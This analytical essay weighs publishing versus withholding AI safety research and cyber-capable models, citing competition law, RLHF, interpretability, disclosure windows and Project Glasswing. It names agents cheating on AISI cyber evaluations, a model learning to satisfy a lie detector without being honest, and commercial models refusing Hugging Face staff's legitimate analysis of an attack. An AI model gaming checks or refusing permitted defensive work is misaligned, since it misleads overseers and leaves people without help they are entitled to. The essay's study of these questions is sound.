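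Methods for inspecting models can have blind spots too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that some automatic measures of how well people can interpret a model's features don't distinguish a trained model from one with random settings. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score on such a measure is poor evidence that a tool has found what a trained model learned. If many laboratories relied on that measure, they could all be overconfident for the same reason.

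Publication makes such mistakes easier to find, since outsiders can examine the tool and try to break it. AISI, for example, reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, an open tool that helps people check their interpretation of an agent's behavior against the full record. But better checking tools help only if people keep using more than one method. Meridian Labs now maintains Petri and helps develop Inspect, so at least some testers should maintain alternatives that don't depend on either.

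These objections are good reasons to change what a developer publishes, but they seldom justify waiting for every competitor to agree. For a tool like Petri, the developer should publish the code and enough scenarios for others to check the method, give the remaining scenarios to an independent tester, and explain what a good score doesn't prove.

### Obstacles to sharing between laboratories

Acting alone also has a legal advantage. The main prohibition in American competition law applies to agreements that restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) concludes that a company that voluntarily paused development, without any agreement with its rivals, would be unlikely to violate that prohibition. By the same reasoning, a company that independently publishes a safety tool has made no agreement for the law to prohibit.

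Cooperation is legally riskier than releasing tools alone because it involves agreements between companies. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and building models together for safety research would probably survive this scrutiny. Companies could get into legal trouble if they also exchanged release dates or pricing plans. A binding agreement to pause development would be much riskier, since a court might treat it as a restriction of output.

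Legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even when the law allows it. The two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Private parties can also sue, so a company can't rely entirely on the goodwill of officials. It may decide that the possible legal costs and bad publicity outweigh the benefits of working together.

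Developers also have a commercial reason not to share safety results, since a competitor may use them to improve its own products. Delaney and colleagues add that some results may have national security implications, and that researchers sometimes don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

It is hard to know how much of developers' reluctance to share comes from competition law. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow, which suggests the concern is genuine. But companies also have an interest in looser competition rules, and legal risk is a convenient excuse for keeping useful research private.

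Felstead suggests several remedies. A 1993 law already gives joint research projects some protection, including a way to limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It excludes restrictions on output, so Congress would have to amend it to protect agreed pauses. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modeled on a 2015 law for cybersecurity threats. New guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but they wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular project before they begin.

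These remedies matter most for work that takes more than publishing a tool. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead sees this as a weakness because deeper cooperation could find problems before release. A company can share a better test with its rivals without permission, but it needs their consent to run it on their unreleased models.

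## Should alignment results be published if they may also speed up capabilities?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Unlike a testing tool such as Petri, which leaves the model unchanged, it can change how developers build models. A method that makes a model do what its developers intend often makes it more useful too. Publishing such a method may help everybody build safer systems, but it may also help careless developers build powerful systems sooner.

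### The flipside of the curse

Under the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see a flipside in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If one state learns how to align very capable AI and shares the method, they expect other states to adopt it, because no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

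Suppose five developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very capable system, and each has a 10% chance of finding a working alignment method beforehand. If they all keep their results private, there is a 10% chance that the first builder has a method. If they publish and everybody adopts what works, the chance rises to 41%, because one success is enough for all five. The 41% is optimistic, since developers who try similar ideas will tend to fail together.

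The argument also depends on rivals applying the method, not just reading about it. If each developer adopts somebody else's method only half the time, the 41% falls to about 25%. Adoption may be patchy because, as Rendall and colleagues themselves point out, building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. A developer that wants above all to win may skip a method that slows it down, and doing so improves its chance of winning.

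Suppose one developer has found a method, and any developer without it is twice as likely to be first as any developer using it. If the developer publishes the method and two of its four rivals adopt it, the chance that the first builder uses it is 43%. If the developer keeps it private, all four rivals go without it, and the chance is only 11%. But if a failure by any developer would be catastrophic, being first matters less, and everyone has to apply the method properly. Even if each of the four rivals has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

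Permissive action links are also an imperfect precedent. They did not give the Soviet Union a more powerful bomb, whereas a method that makes an AI system reliably follow instructions also makes the system more useful to whoever gives them. A state may want its rival to keep control of such a system and still fear what the rival will do with it.

How much this matters depends on how much worse the state thinks it would be for a rival to lose control of a very powerful system than to control it successfully. Suppose the state rates the harm at 100 if the rival loses control and 20 if the rival keeps it. If the method cuts the rival's chance of losing control from 30% to 10%, the expected harm from the rival building the system falls from 44 to 28. Sharing the method is then worthwhile unless it makes the rival much more likely to build the system, for example by raising the chance from 50%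 to more than 79%. If the state instead rates the harm from successful control at 80, the expected harm falls only from 86 to 82, and sharing is a mistake if it raises a 50% chance above about 52%.

Some officials may well think in the second way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead governments to accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The flipside argument is therefore strongest for leaders who regard a rival's success as much less bad than a catastrophe that affects everyone.

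### Who benefits from a published result?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether a publication does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent the misuse. A publication helps attackers little if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. An original insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help groups that can't afford to train a model.

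Defenders also gain little if they already know about the problem. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can spread. These conditions are usually good for software flaws, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. This flaw was harder to fix, because the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system.

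Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk, and more often than in computer security. AI misuse often exploits habits that are useful and hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out benefits unrelated to security, including economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could make misuse worse and still be worth publishing.

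Their main analysis concerns deliberate attacks, but an appendix extends it to accidents, which are closer to the worry about alignment research. There, developers who use the technology negligently or put other goals first take the place of the attackers. The defense can include fixing the technology itself, before or after publication.

By these criteria, alignment results have one large advantage over the master-key flaw. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a solution has to reach only those companies, and all of them have the expertise to use it. But they might take whatever makes their models more useful and neglect the rest. The Goldilocks zone probably includes developers just behind the leaders, who could apply a result they would otherwise have taken months to find.

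Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups have the same harmful finding and each thinks its own paper makes no difference, all ten may publish, even though all ten might have preferred that nobody did. Under this rule, as under the principle of conformity, researchers choose as members of a group.

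The rule is sound advice for people writing a norm for the field. It is less helpful to a researcher who knows that one of the other nine groups will publish next week anyway, since holding back would delay the result by only a week. The researcher should have evidence about that particular group, because a general belief that discoveries are inevitable would justify publishing every paper.

### Openness and the leader's head start

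Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He worries that sharing algorithms and source code would lead to a closer race to build very capable AI.

In a close race, a developer that stops to work on safety may lose its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is eight months ahead has time for this. If it publishes research that saves its rivals three months, its lead shrinks to five, and it must either cut the work short or risk being overtaken by a less careful developer. Safety methods that weaken the system are also harder to use in a close race. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe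 one, only a developer with a long lead can use it.

The harm from publishing therefore depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Z.ai presented a model with cyber skills close to those of Claude Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. If leads in other areas are as short, the leader already can't pause for six months without an agreement, and publishing an alignment method limits its options less than Bostrom feared.

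Bostrom also gives reasons to think outsiders contribute more to safety than to capabilities. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its power, because they get more objective feedback about its power. Outside researchers can correct this bias, and since safety is a public good, they may be more willing than the developer to work on it. Openness can also reduce the pressure to race, because developers that expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

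The best policy may change over time. A result published many years before very capable AI will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters, so publishing it early does little harm. Bostrom notes that a developer could start open and become secretive later, but its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the benefits.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known alignment result with commercial uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits goals that are hard to write down but easy to recognize, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual version predicts that people will prefer A with probability

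1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research between 2017 and 2020, mostly at OpenAI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and two months later the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work against people who think it did more harm than good. He argues that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He says it would become more important, but that other people would then have developed it anyway. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have left an "overhang", with people underestimating what existing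 models could do and then facing a more abrupt change.

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one critic thought that RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Others thought people were mainly impressed by a free, easy-to-use chatbot.

The most direct evidence comes from two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later argued that the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed how much worse a product was without RLHF, but this argument relied on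 an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

The two sides were closer than they had seemed once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring very capable AI one to two weeks closer, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it one to four weeks closer. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly toward very capable AI than most investment and would therefore matter three to five times as much, which would turn one to two weeks into three to ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than this.

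These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the share due to alignment researchers is smaller. Suppose ChatGPT brought very capable AI ten weeks closer, RLHF accounted for half of that effect, and there was an even chance that OpenAI would otherwise have found something equally good. The research would then have brought very capable AI two and a half weeks closer. If ChatGPT's total effect was only one week, the research's share would be less than two days. Nobody measured any of these quantities, and the participants made their guesses within months of ChatGPT's launch.

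Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is also uncertain. He told critics that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something just as good. One critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if persuaded that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the research had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science.

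He is right, but the same is true of the harm. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, publishing it gave careful developers an extra year of experience and commercial developers an extra year of better products. The defense that somebody else would have done it reduces both the benefit and the harm. It favors publication only if companies would have rediscovered the commercial part quickly and the safety part slowly, which is plausible because only the commercial part would have made them money.

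The safety benefits are real but limited. RLHF made chatbots less likely to insult people, and other researchers built on it. In constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human judges. But RLHF depends on people recognizing good answers, and Delaney and colleagues note that this becomes harder as models produce work that people don't fully understand. Christiano himself doesn't think improving RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

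On these figures, publishing RLHF was probably not the serious mistake that its harshest critics describe, but this is far from certain because there is a small chance that it affected the race much more. The case also shows a problem with the flipside argument. Companies adopted RLHF quickly because it made their products better. A method that improved safety without making models more useful would be less dangerous to publish, but it would be much harder to persuade careless rivals to use it.

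### Interpretability

The dispute over mechanistic interpretability is mostly about future harm. In 2023 some safety researchers worried that interpretability had contributed to H3, a new design for language models. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan then asked whether such findings might advance capabilities faster than alignment. They concluded that there is no general answer, and that whether to publish a result depends mainly on how much it helps alignment and how much it helps capabilities.

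The evidence of past harm is mixed. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an essay about H3, Chan said he knew of several papers that credited interpretability for a capability gain, but none whose gains had reached the best models. He cautioned that this doesn't make it safe to publish everything, since a single lasting gain could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts more informal work as interpretability and concludes that studying how models direct their attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of the disagreement is therefore about which research counts as interpretability.

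Supporters of publication say that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that sharing results helps the smaller field much more. A simple model shows when this is enough. Suppose safety research needs T_s years at its present pace and dangerous systems are T_c years away. If publication speeds up safety research by a fraction a and capabilities by a fraction c, the safety work finishes in time when

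(1 + a) / (1 + c) > T_s / T_c.

If safety research needs six years and dangerous systems are five years away, publication must speed up safety research by more than 20% for it to finish first, even if capabilities don't speed up at all. If publication also speeds up capabilities by 2%, the requirement rises only to 22.4%. One person quoted in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's essay would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everybody could then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a capabilities speedup of about 10%, which would require safety research to go at least 32% faster.

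The same person argues that secrecy especially harms interpretability research because it produces tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults. Delaney and colleagues add that academics can contribute without access to the largest models. Outsiders can therefore do more with a published interpretability result than with a result that requires a company's computing budget.

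The strongest argument against publication is that understanding useful for alignment may be hard to separate from understanding that speeds up capabilities. One commenter imagines a tool good enough to let a researcher rewrite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as ordinary code without a neural network. Knowledge that complete would also help people build better systems. The commenter thinks present tools are harmless only because they reveal so little, and that they do little for alignment for the same reason.

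If this is right, a policy of publishing everything because past results were harmless would stop being safe once the research began to succeed. But the commenter offers no evidence that the two benefits always grow together, and some results seem to be exceptions. A reliable way to detect when a model is lying would help people supervise it without obviously helping them train a more powerful one.

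Publishing a lie detector has a different risk, because another developer could use it to train models, either deliberately or to get better scores. A commenter on Christiano's essay describes a model that is rewarded in training whenever a detector classifies its internal activity as truthful. The model may learn to satisfy the detector instead of to be honest. The detector would then be least reliable on that developer's models. As with Petri's scenarios, a researcher can publish the method and reserve some trained detectors for independent testers.

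A vague worry that a paper might speed up capabilities is a weak reason to withhold it. One commenter would hold back an interpretability result if its author strongly suspected that it advanced capabilities, but not just because this kind of research might. An author has a reason to wait if they can name the change another developer would make to its training and roughly how much that would gain. Otherwise, they have little to weigh against the benefit of having other people check the work.

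### Private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, went much further. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. Two years later it reported limited progress on the research it had been most excited about, and by 2024 it was prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research.

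This doesn't show that secrecy caused the research to fail, because most attempts at hard problems fail. But secrecy had an obvious drawback for MIRI. A company that trains the most capable models can apply a private alignment method to its own systems. MIRI trained no such models, so a private method could have protected people only if MIRI had eventually given it to someone who did. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from finding mistakes or suggesting a better direction.

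### Publishing later or to fewer people

A developer can also share a result with selected laboratories before publishing it, or instead of publishing it. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and all five are initially equally likely to be the first to build a very capable system. Two careful rivals would each adopt a new alignment method with 90% probability, and two careless rivals would each adopt it with 30% probability. The table compares the developer's options, allowing for the chance that the careless rivals use a published method mainly to speed up their work.

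| What the developer does | Chance that the first builder uses the method |
|---|---|
| Keeps it private | 20% |
| Shares it with the two careful rivals | 56% |
| Publishes it, and nobody's relative speed changes | 68% |
| Publishes it, and each careless rival becomes twice as likely to be first as each of the others | 57% |
| Publishes it, and each careless rival becomes three times as likely to be first as each of the others | 51% |

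Sharing a result only with the careful rivals gives three quarters of the gain from publishing it. Publishing remains slightly better until it makes each careless rival a little more than twice as likely to be first as each of the others. Few alignment results would change the race that much, so most are better published. The table leaves out the harm from very capable AI arriving sooner for everyone, so the real threshold is lower for a method with large commercial benefits.

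Sharing results only within a selected group is hard to sustain. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay suggests invitation-only workshops as a less risky way to attract good researchers. But any member of a trusted group can reveal what the group knows, so the member most optimistic about releasing a result may decide for everyone. If each of ten organizations independently has a 5% chance of leaking a result in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. People who change jobs also take ideas with them. Requiring every member's consent to publish would instead let any one member block publication.

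Sharing a result only within a trusted group may also exclude the people who most need it. Rendall and colleagues want Chinese experts to join existing international forums on AI safety. If American companies shared an alignment method only with each other, they would leave out developers whose loss of control over an AI system could harm Americans just as much.

Delaying publication is most useful when someone can use the time to reduce the risk. If a researcher discovers a way to make models ignore their safety training, the affected developers should hear about it first so that they can fix it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, criticized OpenAI for withholding the full model much longer than the month or so that security researchers often wait before disclosing a flaw. A month is enough for many software flaws because patches are quick to write, but a weakness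 that developers can fix only by retraining a model may justify a longer wait.

An alignment method usually has no such fix to wait for, so delay postpones its benefits along with its harms. If rivals each start a major training run every six months, at staggered times, about half of them will start a run without the method during a three-month delay. Waiting is justified if the developer needs the time to remove a part that mainly helps capabilities, or to check that the method works. Otherwise the developer should publish, perhaps leaving out code or data that would save a careless rival work without helping anyone check the result.

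If the method would clearly make models much more capable, the developer should first offer it to the laboratories closest to building very capable systems and ask what they would do with it. The developer should also set a date for reconsidering publication. Without one, a temporary delay can become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it.

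## Does withholding a defensive capability delay attackers or defenders?

Withholding an AI model that finds software flaws delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. The delay can let defenders repair their programs before attackers have anything similar. But if attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, restriction may hold back defenders more.

### Who finds a substitute first?

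In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes this problem with a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal a restricted AI model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign rival's model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever they can easily get. Defenders, the many organizations and volunteers who maintain software, often lack the sophisticated attackers' means of access.

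Each member of a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of having one after t years is then

1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders have a substitute.

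Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, but makes no difference to those who would have had a substitute anyway. A year later, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders have the capability only because the model was published. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps defenders more.

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ. Under restriction, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ has access for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. With his ρ of 0.35, this is 73% for sophisticated attackers and 67% for defenders. The share rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. If the rates were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 3.7 times as much access for attackers as for defenders after one year.

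Commey himself calls these results elementary. They are useful mainly because they replace a vague claim that restriction "buys time" with two quantities that somebody could try to measure. They also state more precisely Shevlane and Dafoe's point that publication helps attackers little if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway.

### What can reverse the ranking

Even if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a developer shouldn't necessarily publish. For example, the model may be more useful for attack than for defense. At the baseline rates, publication helps sophisticated attackers more than it helps defenders after one year if the attackers get at least 28% more out of the model.

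Opportunistic attackers matter more because they have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them the whole capability. Suppose a unit of capability lets sophisticated attackers do as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. After a year, publication has given defenders 0.50 units and sophisticated attackers 0.39, a net gain of 0.11, but it has also given opportunistic attackers a full unit. Publication then does more harm than good if opportunistic attackers would do more than 11% as much damage with the model as sophisticated ones.

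Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should also count losses that it could never undo. Publication may still be a mistake even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model and restriction no longer delays it. With a discount rate of 0.35, a benefit of 1 every year from better defense is worth about 2.9 in total. A 1% chance of an irreversible loss of 300 would outweigh that benefit, because the expected loss is 3.

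The developer's preference is a poor guide to which policy is best. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may also publish too readily if publishing gains it market share while other people suffer the misuse.

### What the simulations found

Commey compares four policies. A developer can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards from published weights, but many opportunistic attackers won't. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%.

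With the baseline numbers, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, in which selected defenders have the model before everyone else. It performs slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards and much better than permanent control. The simulation capped the window at two years, and Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations where misuse was lowest and 38.2% of those where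 it was highest.

These percentages depend on input ranges that Commey chose himself, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, when it won almost as often as publication with safeguards. He also fixed the ranking of the policies' general benefits in advance, with the most open policy ranked highest.

Nobody has measured the two substitution rates, and the model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is unrealistic when the substitute is a published AI model. Once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. The advantage then depends on who can put them to use sooner. When Commey allowed for delays between obtaining an AI model and using it, immediate publication with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only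 if defenders put the AI model to use before sophisticated attackers did.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A head start protects nobody until defenders have found their flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes. Suppose selected defenders finish this work at a rate of μ per year, taking 1/μ years on average, and the developer publishes the model after τ years. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes it.

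The chance that defenders finish at around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from 0 to τ gives

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

The first bracket is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the developer never publishes. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication. The first two columns of results in the table use Commey's baseline rate for attackers, 0.95. The last column assumes attackers need only four months on average.

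| Average time defenders need | Six-month window | One-year window | Six-month window, faster attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Three months | 74% | 80% | 55% |
| Six months | 52% | 64% | 37% |
| One year | 32% | 44% | 22% |
| Two years | 18% | 26% | 12% |

Working faster usually helps defenders more than a longer window does. If they need six months on average, doubling the window to a year raises their chance of success from 52% to 64%. Halving the time they need raises it to 74%. Defenders who take two years gain little from either window.

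The formula describes one typical defender, but an attacker may need only one victim. If ten organizations each need three months on average and work independently, about 74% will finish within a six-month window, but the chance that all ten finish is only about 16%. A window can protect most of its recipients and still leave attackers with a target, and it does nothing for organizations that never received the model.

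Adding recipients improves coverage but increases the risk of a leak, which Commey's formula leaves out. If each of 200 organizations has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, there is an 87% chance that at least one does in a given year. A leak is less serious when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. If the recipients have the weights, one leak can end the window for everyone.

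### How long to keep a flaw secret

Security researchers faced a similar choice long before AI. Somebody who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes it later. Waiting longer gives the vendor more time to write a patch, but an attacker may discover the same flaw in the meantime. Commey notes that a defender-first window has the same structure. Attackers may obtain a substitute for the withheld capability before defenders finish their work.

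In a 2008 paper, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled how long a vulnerability should be kept secret. In their model, a vendor typically patches more slowly than would be best for society, because its customers suffer part of the harm. A disclosure deadline makes the vendor work faster, so the best period of secrecy is shorter than the vendor would like. A later study of real vendors by Arora and other co-authors found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

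This is a reason for a developer to tell defenders when it plans to publish a model, so that they have a deadline too. But a deadline helps only if they can work faster. It may persuade a software company to move engineers from new features to security, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings may have no more hours to give.

The usual period of secrecy about a flaw is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). AI makes this secrecy harder to justify, because more people can now find the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen another researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

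An outsider with a 10% chance each month of finding a secret flaw has a 27% chance of finding it within 90 days. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the 90-day chance rises to 66%. Details of a secret flaw can also leak. A later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, two widely used programming platforms, leaked before the agreed dates in October and November 2026, so the maintainers had to rush out their fixes.

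Attackers can learn from a patch while users are still installing it, so the danger continues after its release. Google's security researchers found at least one criminal operation that no longer needed a person for this step, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The defenders' time in the formula should therefore include the time users take to install the patch.

### Project Glasswing

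On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first. The first group included more than 40 organizations in addition to Anthropic's named launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and Google.

After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

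Progress was much slower for open-source software. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws. It had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic said it was still early in the 90-day period, and that some patches appear without announcement. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

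VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. The number of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, but the ledger listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September.

The true number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic. The ledger must also omit some of the partners' work on their own software, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in Firefox than the ledger's total.

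The number of dangerous flaws is probably lower than the headline figures. By May human reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that sends reports to open-source projects that ask for them. Of 34 published reports about curl, a program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, isn't a disinterested critic, because the company sells information about software flaws, but the maintainers' ratings don't depend on his opinion.

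VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and reads this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because low exploitation is normal. According to Hackaday, about 95,000 flaws received a public number in 2026, and only around 200 of them appeared on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to have exploited. Exploitation would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

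The contrast between Mozilla and the volunteer projects fits the table above. Organizations with their own security engineers can finish within weeks, so a window of a few months is probably long enough for them, but volunteer projects may need a year or more. According to Anthropic's figures, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on public sale. This is a further hint that access to the strongest model wasn't the main obstacle.

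It is harder to tell how much safer Glasswing made its partners. The Romanian outlet Mediafax, in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, reproduces a social-media summary of a paper on this. The paper compared 13 large American partners with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excludes from the program. The partners disclosed about 120% more flaws. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The second comparison is fairer, though Anthropic chose the partners and may have picked firms that were about to improve anyway. Disclosed flaws are also an imperfect measure of safety. According to the summary, independent bug hunters moved from the partners' software to other companies', which would spread some of the benefit to firms outside the program.

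In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos, the restricted model, finds flaws better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the data that would let outsiders check. If he is right, the restriction did little to delay attackers or to hinder the defenders it excluded.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the program was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. The program covered at most about one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates the program's reach, since Anthropic estimated that an attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people.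 But users of the partners' software still have to install the fixes, and small organizations are often slow to do so.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started a similar program, Daybreak, in May 2026 and split it into two levels in August. It explained in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use AI on a large scale. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards that allow more defensive work than usual. Daybreak Red offers specialized models for people who test systems for flaws as an attacker would.

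The program responded to a problem caused by restriction. Many defenders had found that AI models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The clearest example is from July, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained malicious code. They finished the job with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model that they ran on their own machines. As Commey cautions, this is one case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay a response.

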